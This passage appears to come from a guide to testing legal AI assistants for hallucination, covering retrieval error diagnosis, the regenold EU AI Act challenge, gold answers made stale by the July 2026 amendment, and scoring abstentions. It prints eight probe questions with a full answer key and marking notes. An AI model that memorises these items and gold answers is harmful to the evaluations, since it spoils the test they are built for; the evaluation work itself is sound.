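As with citations, the rate per claim and the rate per answer are both useful. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per GDPR answer, so an evaluator who reported only the 1.5% rate per claim would hide that one answer in five needs correcting.

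Das and colleagues also report separate rates for claims that the evidence contradicts, but these are hard to interpret. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, 16.6% of answers contain a contradicted claim, twice the share that contain any hallucinated claim. The first share can't be larger than the second if both use the same evidence.

A legal expert wrote another 142 questions as a check. Some of them, like the Saudi traps, assumed a rule that doesn't exist. When GPT-5 used keyword search, 31% of its answers to these false-premise questions about the GDPR contained a hallucinated claim, compared with 16% of its answers to general research questions. There were only 26 false-premise questions, so the gap is uncertain. Retrieval may not help much with such questions, because a search for a nonexistent duty will usually return passages about real ones.

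These models and both laws are now old. The study also didn't test the models without retrieval, so it doesn't show how much retrieval helped.

### Finding the cause of an error

A cited source is poor evidence that the search worked. In the canary study, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to ordinary questions came with sources, as did all of Gemini's. The evaluator has to save the passages that the search returned and read them beside the reply. For the HIPAA question, with both the old and the new rule in the store, the main patterns would be:

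| Passages returned | Reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit | "My documents don't cover this" | Failed search |
| Nothing about the limit | "60 days" | Failed search, then an answer from memory |
| The old rule only | "60 days" | An outdated page |
| The new rule | "30 days" | Misreading, since 30 days is only the extension |
| The new rule | "60 days" | An answer from memory despite the passage |

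The third row is ambiguous, because the model might have remembered the 60 days without using the page. To find out, the evaluator can make a copy of the store, change the figure on the old page to 52 days, and repeat the question. The model used the page if it now answers 52 days, and its memory if it still answers 60. To confirm a failed search, the evaluator can attach the right passage to the question. If the model then answers correctly, the search was at fault.

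Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, automated this kind of diagnosis. Their program first checks whether the model received enough of the relevant text. If so, it attributes the error to the model. Otherwise it works back through the earlier stages: ranking the passages, searching for them, and splitting the documents into passages. It matched human reviewers on the stage at fault for only 57.8% of errors, and on the specific type of error for 40.3%. For a set of 40 probes, it makes more sense for a person to diagnose the errors.

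Real legal errors can be harder to classify. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of STARA, a tool for researching statutes, with the US Department of Labor's survey of state unemployment insurance laws. STARA misread a Michigan law about sharing food stamp information as authority to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. In another misreading, it reported a Michigan benefit formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The state still prints the old formula in its current code, so a filter that selects versions by date, like the one in the German study, wouldn't necessarily remove it.

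Some apparent search failures occurred because the relevant texts were missing from the store. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on part-time work were in regulations or policy documents, but the tool searched only statutes, so improving the search would not have found them.

Gold answers can also be wrong. STARA reported a law that the official survey didn't list in 181 cases, and it was right in 135 of them. Correcting the gold answers raised its measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, checked errors this thoroughly only for that tool, so the corrected figure isn't comparable with those of competing commercial tools.

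## A worked question set on the 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products (Annex I) or systems for sensitive uses such as biometric identification (Annex III). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act while a public test of AI assistants on the original text was still under way. The test shows how such a change affects an unfinished evaluation, and the amendment can be used to write new probes.

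### The regenold challenge

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a challenge that regenold, a German regulatory-affairs company, ran from May to August 2026. One author prepared its 110 open-ended questions and another reviewed them. Each question comes with a reference answer and up to five marking criteria, and 98 also list the articles or annexes that the reply should cite. One question asks when a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk". A full answer has to mention, among other points, that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and it should cite Article 51.

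GPT-5.4 marked every criterion as a pass or a fail. Under strict scoring, a reply counts as correct only if it passes all the criteria for its question. A program compared the citations with the expected list, and its strict version also checked the first subdivision (the 4 in Article 50.4). The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, which also cover brevity, tone and speed.

Every system took the test in two modes. In easy mode, it received only the question. In hard mode, a prepared nine-turn conversation preceded the question. After the system replied, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and repeated the question, and only the second reply counted.

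Five of about 50 invited organizations entered a purpose-built assistant. The three baselines were GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with retrieval from the official text, and an unnamed model with built-in search. The table gives strict scores in percent.

| System | Answers, easy | Answers, hard | References, easy | References, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 86.4 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
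| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 82.3 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
| Unnamed model with search | 70.9 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 51.3 |

Pharos Labs had the highest overall score in both modes, and Ansvar AI had the second highest. No other entrant beat all three baselines. But GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval answered about as many questions correctly as either of them. Pharos Labs won mostly by writing shorter answers and citing fewer unnecessary articles, which matters to a busy reader but is weak evidence about hallucination.

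The objection in hard mode hurt performance less than Virgolin and colleagues expected, and two of the weaker systems improved. The researchers suggest that the objection prompted those two systems to correct poor first answers. The longer conversation could also have contributed, since hard mode introduced it together with the objection. Scoring the first replies as well would have shown how many answers changed from right to wrong.

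The challenge tests correctness, and an abstention gets no marks on a question with criteria to meet. A reply that meets every criterion and adds an invented duty can still get full marks, as Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge. Some reasonably cautious replies also lost marks. The question that systems failed most often was whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. Only a clear "no" met the criterion, and replies failed 45 of 48 judgments, typically for answering "not necessarily". Yet "not necessarily" looks like the better answer, because the challenge's own prepared conversation in hard mode includes the point that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

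### Gold answers older than the law

The gold answers describe the law as of 1 May 2026, but the amendment entered into force on 27 July, and entrants took the test in turn until about mid-August. A system tested in August could therefore lose points for correctly reporting the law in force at the time.

At least three of the published questions have this problem:

- One asks when Article 10(5) lets a provider process sensitive personal data to correct bias. The amendment deleted that paragraph and moved the rule, with some changes, to a new Article 4a.
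- Another asks whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment ties this exemption to the later dates on which the high-risk rules now start.
- A third concerns an industrial robot under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The expected references are Articles 43.3 and 71.1, but the amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which neither article applies.

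On the robot question, a system that read the new text and cited only the provisions now in force would get zero for references, while a system with no information about the amendment could get full marks. The grader could not allow for the amendment because it was instructed never to question the criteria. That instruction keeps a grader from marking by its own outdated knowledge, but it also makes the grader apply outdated criteria. A human reviewer agreed with the grader on all 50 judgments in a sample, which shows that the grader applied the criteria well but doesn't show whether the criteria were still right.

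Three questions are worth 2.7 percentage points under strict scoring, and the top four systems in easy mode were within 1.2 points of each other. The amendment could therefore have changed their order, although there is no evidence that it did. It could also explain why GPT-5.5 with web search fell behind GPT-5.5 with retrieval in hard mode, but poor search results could explain that equally well.

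Virgolin and colleagues state the 1 May date and describe the benchmark as a test on the original text, but the baselines' instructions described the models only as experts on the EU AI Act and included no date. Adding "as of 1 May 2026" to every question would have fixed this. For a test already under way, an evaluator can store a second gold answer for each affected question and report results for both dates.

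### Three versions of the same rules

The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026. It began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025. Several rules differ between the original Act, the proposal and the final text.

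| Rule | 2024 Act | Proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the requirements for Annex III high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, and 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for generative AI systems already on the market to mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Registration of Annex III systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with fewer details |
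| Staff's AI literacy | Companies must ensure it | The Commission and member states encourage companies to ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| "Nudifier" systems | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Nudifiers are AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers video and audio. It applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable, reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

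The final text gives instructions for changing the Act, much as the German gazette does. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, is easier to read and helps in finding candidate questions, but the gold answers should still come from the Official Journal.

Some obvious questions are poor probes because a model can answer them correctly without having been trained on the final text. The best-known change is the delay for high-risk systems, but the proposal already included the new date as the latest possible one. Companies are responsible for AI literacy under both the old Act and the final one, so only a model that treats the proposal as law would get that question wrong. The maximum fine for breaking the nudifier ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual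 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), but the 2024 Act already set that ceiling for every prohibited practice.

### Which drafts a model could have read

GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026 and that of the current Claude models ends in June, both before the final text was published. But much of the text's content was public earlier. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, the two reached agreement on 7 May, and Parliament approved the deal on 16 June.

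GPT-6 Astra could therefore have learned the proposal and both negotiating positions, but not the agreement. The Claude models could have learned the agreement as well, so a correct answer from them might come from training. The Omnibus questions are better suited to testing GPT-6 Astra, and the November HIPAA rule is a safer subject for testing Claude.

Before using a question, an evaluator should check whether any draft contains the gold answer. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working table of 8 May, sets the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions beside the draft agreement, so the check is quick. If Parliament's or the Council's March position already contains the final date, the question is unsuitable for GPT-6 Astra too.

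Asking about the draft directly, in a separate conversation, also helps explain the model's reply about the final text. For the marking deadline, the extra question would be "What deadline did the Commission propose in November 2025?"

| Asked about the proposal | Asked about the final text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "2 February 2027" | Abstains | The model knows the draft and does not treat it as law |
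| "2 February 2027" | "2 February 2027" | The model treats the draft as law |
| "2 February 2027" | "2 December 2026" | The model has seen the agreement or the final text, or guessed |
| Abstains | "2 August 2026" | The model knows only the 2024 Act |

A draft date given as law counts as a fabrication, like the 30 days from the 2021 HIPAA proposal. It should have its own label in the records, because the model learned the date from a real document and got the document's status wrong, rather than inventing a date with no source.

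### Eight items

The set has six probes and two answerable controls. Each question names the version of the law, so a later amendment will not make the gold answer ambiguous.

| Item | Question | As-of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact fact | Under Article 43(3) of the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026, by what date must notified bodies approved under EU product-safety laws apply for designation under the AI Act? | 5 December 2026 |
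| 2. Old against new | Under the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026, from what date do the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply? | 5 December 2026 |
| 3. Draft against final | Under the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026, by what date must providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 comply with the duty to mark AI-generated output? | 5 December 2026 |
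| 4. New prohibition | Which point of Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent? | 5 December 2026 |
| 5. False premise | The July 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act abolished registration for Annex III systems that their providers consider not high-risk. What replaced it? | 5 December 2026 |
| 6. Invented article | What does Article 75e of the EU AI Act, added in July 2026, require? | 5 December 2026 |
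| 7. Matched control | Under the EU AI Act as published in July 2024, from what date would the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply? | 12 July 2024 |
| 8. Control | Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act as published in July 2024, above what amount of training compute does the law presume that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities? | 12 July 2024 |

Notified bodies are organizations that EU countries approve to check products before sale. In the answer key, "Omnibus" means the amending regulation and "Act" means the 2024 law. EUR-Lex lists both with their Official Journal references.

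| Item | Gold answer | Source | Marking notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 January 2028 | Omnibus, Article 1(19), replacing Article 43(3) of the Act, second subparagraph | Allow no tolerance. 27 January 2028 is wrong |
| 2 | 2 December 2027 | Omnibus, Article 1(40)(b), amending Article 113, third paragraph, point (c)(i) | 2 August 2026 is stale. 2 August 2028 is wrong, because it is the date for Annex I |
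| 3 | 2 December 2026 | Omnibus, Article 1(39)(b), adding Article 111(4) | 2 August 2026 is stale. 2 February 2027 is a fabrication from the draft |
| 4 | Point (ba) | Omnibus, Article 1(7)(a) | Point (bb) is wrong, because it covers child sexual abuse material. "The Act has no such ban" is a denial |
| 5 | Nothing replaced it, because registration remains, with fewer details required | Act, Article 49(2); Omnibus, Article 1(42) and recital 22 | Accepting the premise is a fabrication from the draft |
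| 6 | The article does not exist | Omnibus, Article 1(32), which adds only Articles 75a to 75d after Article 75 | Any description of its content is a fabrication |
| 7 | 2 August 2026 | Act, Article 113 | 2 December 2027 is wrong, because it comes from the amended text |
| 8 | 10²⁵ FLOPs | Act, Article 51 | An abstention lowers coverage on the controls |

A model could almost work out the answer to item 1. The proposal gave notified bodies 18 months, which would end on 27 January 2028 if counted from the Omnibus's entry into force. The final text gives 28 January 2028, so a one-day tolerance would cause the same problem as with the HIPAA effective date.

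Item 2 stays in the set because people are likely to ask it and the outdated answer is easy to recognize. Since its content also appears in the proposal, a correct reply is weak evidence that the model has seen the final text.

Item 4 asks for a point instead of a date because the ban starts on 2 December 2026, which is also the answer to item 3. Dates in this law are also fairly easy to guess, because most of those in the table of versions fall on the second day of February, August or December, and a model that has learned this pattern has few dates to choose from. By contrast, points (a) to (h) of Article 5(1) already existed, so a model inventing a new point would probably choose (i).

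Item 5 uses a premise that was true of the proposal. A model that knows only the 2024 Act might reject the premise because that Act requires registration. That reply counts as correct, but the evaluator should note whether it mentions the reduced details, since only that part is new. Item 5 tests what the text contains, not whether a provider must register anything today, which is harder to settle because the rule for deciding that an Annex III system is not high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

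On item 6, "I don't know" and "that article doesn't exist" earn the same credit but get separate labels, as with the trap questions on Saudi law. A larger set could pair item 6 with a question about a real article, such as Article 75b, which lets the EU's AI Office make a company's commitments binding.

Two controls are too few, and the compute threshold is famous. A full set would need controls as obscure as item 1.

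### One complete record

Filled in for item 3, the record of an item's dates, sources and checks might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and prompt | The exact wording of item 3, followed by "If you do not know this rule, say so instead of guessing." |
| As-of date | 5 December 2026 |
| Gold answer | 2 December 2026 |
| Supporting passage | "in order to comply with Article 50(2) by 2 December 2026" |
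| Location | Official Journal, L series, 2026/1744, Article 1(39)(b) |
| Official publication | 24 July 2026 |
| First public appearance of the answer | Probably 7 May 2026; check both March positions |
| Stale answer | 2 August 2026 |
| Answer from the draft | 2 February 2027 |
| Abstention | The reply gives no date for the final rule and says it does not know |
| Matched control | Item 7 |
| Related items | Any question whose answer is the start of the nudifier ban |
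| Guessing rate | Measure with an older open-weight model |
| Checked by | Name and date |
| Review date | When a tested model's cutoff passes the first public appearance, or when the EU amends Article 111 |

### Marking hedged replies

Evaluators should settle the treatment of hedges before seeing any replies. These invented replies to item 3 cover the common cases.

| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| "Probably 2 December 2026, but check the Official Journal." | Correct |
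| "I believe it is 2 February 2027, though I may be out of date." | Fabrication, from the draft |
| "The Commission proposed 2 February 2027. I don't know the final date." | Abstention |
| "It was 2 August 2026 under the original Act. I can't say whether that has changed." | Abstention |
| "Either 2 December 2026 or 2 February 2027." | Wrong |
| "I don't know the date. The amendment also bans chatbots for children." | Abstention, with a fabricated side claim |

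A hedged date for the final rule still counts as an answer. The reply with two dates is scored as wrong because a model could otherwise list every plausible date and always include the right one. It is not scored as an abstention because it would leave the user with a false date and no reason to suspect that the model was guessing, although this is arguable since the reply admits some doubt.

The regenold results suggest a further rule for yes/no questions. "Not necessarily" should pass if the official text contains an exception and the reply names it. A reply that doesn't name the exception is too vague to count as correct.

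### Scoring three systems

Suppose an evaluator extends the set to 40 probes and 20 controls and gives it to three hypothetical systems. The counts are in the order correct, wrong, abstained. The last two columns show points per question at error penalties of *k* = 1 and *k* = 4.

| System | Probes | Controls | Accuracy | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 30 / 6 | 18 / 1 / 1 | 37% | −0.15 | −1.70 |
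| B | 1 / 5 / 34 | 15 / 1 / 4 | 27% | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| C | 0 / 0 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

System A has 22 correct answers and 31 wrong ones in total, so its scores are (22 − 31)/60 = −0.15 and (22 − 4 × 31)/60 = −1.70. System B has 16 correct and 6 wrong, so its scores are (16 − 6)/60 = +0.17 and (16 − 24)/60 = −0.13.

A, B and C rank in a different order in each column. A ranks first on accuracy; it answers almost everything and is usually wrong about the new law. B ranks first at *k* = 1. C, which answers no questions, ranks first at *k* = 4, where answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. B falls below C once the penalty exceeds 16/6, or about 2.7.

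Splitting the scores shows what happened.

| System | Probes, *k* = 1 | Probes, *k* = 4 | Coverage on probes | Controls, *k* = 1 | Controls, *k* = 4 | Coverage on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.65 | −2.90 | 85% | +0.85 | +0.70 | 95% |
| B | −0.10 | −0.48 | 15% | +0.70 | +0.55 | 80% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

C rightly ranks first on the probes, because abstaining is the correct reply to nearly all of them, but it ranks last on the controls at both penalties. The combined score hides C's poor result on the controls because the set has twice as many probes as controls. With 20 probes and 40 controls, and the same performance on each type, B's combined score at *k* = 4 would be (20 × −0.475 + 40 × 0.55)/60 = +0.21, ahead of C. The evaluator's choice of mix, which has nothing to do with the systems, would therefore determine whether abstaining wins.

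Buyers can also use the separate scores to weight probes and controls by their own mix of questions. B beats A on probes by 0.55 points per question at *k* = 1, and A beats B on controls by 0.15. A is therefore the better choice at that penalty only if fewer than 0.15/(0.15 + 0.55), or about 21%, of a team's questions concern rules newer than the model's training data. At *k* = 4 the threshold falls to about 6%.

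If a test has to produce a ranking, the evaluator could require a minimum coverage on the controls, say 75%, and rank the systems that reach it by their scores on the probes. C would be excluded, and B would rank above A. The 75% is arbitrary, so the evaluator should set the threshold in advance. The evaluator should also require a minimum accuracy on the controls, since a system could otherwise reach the threshold by guessing.

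### How many questions are enough

If a system fabricates answers to 20 of 100 probes, the 95% confidence interval for its 20% rate runs from about 13% to 29%. With 400 probes and the same rate, the interval is still 16% to 24%. On 40 probes, B's five wrong answers give an interval of roughly 5% to 26%, and A's 30 wrong answers give 60% to 86%. Forty probes are therefore more than enough to distinguish A from B, but not enough to distinguish B from a system with eight wrong answers.

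These intervals assume that each question is separate evidence. Questions about the same document are not, because a model that has seen one news report on the Omnibus may answer several of them. A common correction divides the number of questions by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of questions per document and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same document. Suppose the 100 probes cover ten documents, with ten questions each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 probes carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval for a 20% rate widens to about 9% to 38%.

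If all the probes come from the Omnibus, the correction cannot help, because one document cannot show how much results vary between documents. The results would describe how a system handles the Omnibus, not new regulations in general. An evaluator would learn more from five probes on each of eight new rules than from 40 on one. With several documents, the evaluator can also estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time.

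Repeating a question shows whether a model's answers are stable, but each question should count only once in the interval, as in the test of commercial retrieval products.

### When items expire

A probe expires for a model once that model could have learned the answer. The answer to item 3 was probably public from 7 May 2026, more than two months before the official text appeared, so the item is already doubtful for the current Claude models. An expired probe can become a control for later models if its gold answer is still correct.

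Gold answers go out of date at different times. The nudifier ban was already in the Act on 1 December 2026 but did not apply until 2 December, so a question about whether a company may sell such a system has different answers on those two dates. Further changes are likely. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Test writers should either hold questions about which safeguards are adequate until the final version is published or name the draft in the question.

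Several generations of models can be released before other dates arrive. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws can replace some of the high-risk requirements, so questions about those requirements need a review by then. Questions about some other provisions can be reviewed later. According to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), the Omnibus did not suspend duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose AI models.

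Publishing a test item can also make it useless for testing later models. Regenold has released its benchmark, so a future model may train on the questions and gold answers. An AI Act question set on Hugging Face has a column for a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find and remove copies from training data. (Do Rosario and colleagues use "canaries" differently, to mean unanswerable questions.) The string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions include it. An evaluator who wants to reuse a set should therefore publish a few sample items, keep the rest private, and write new probes whenever a tested model has a training cutoff later than the material the old ones cover.
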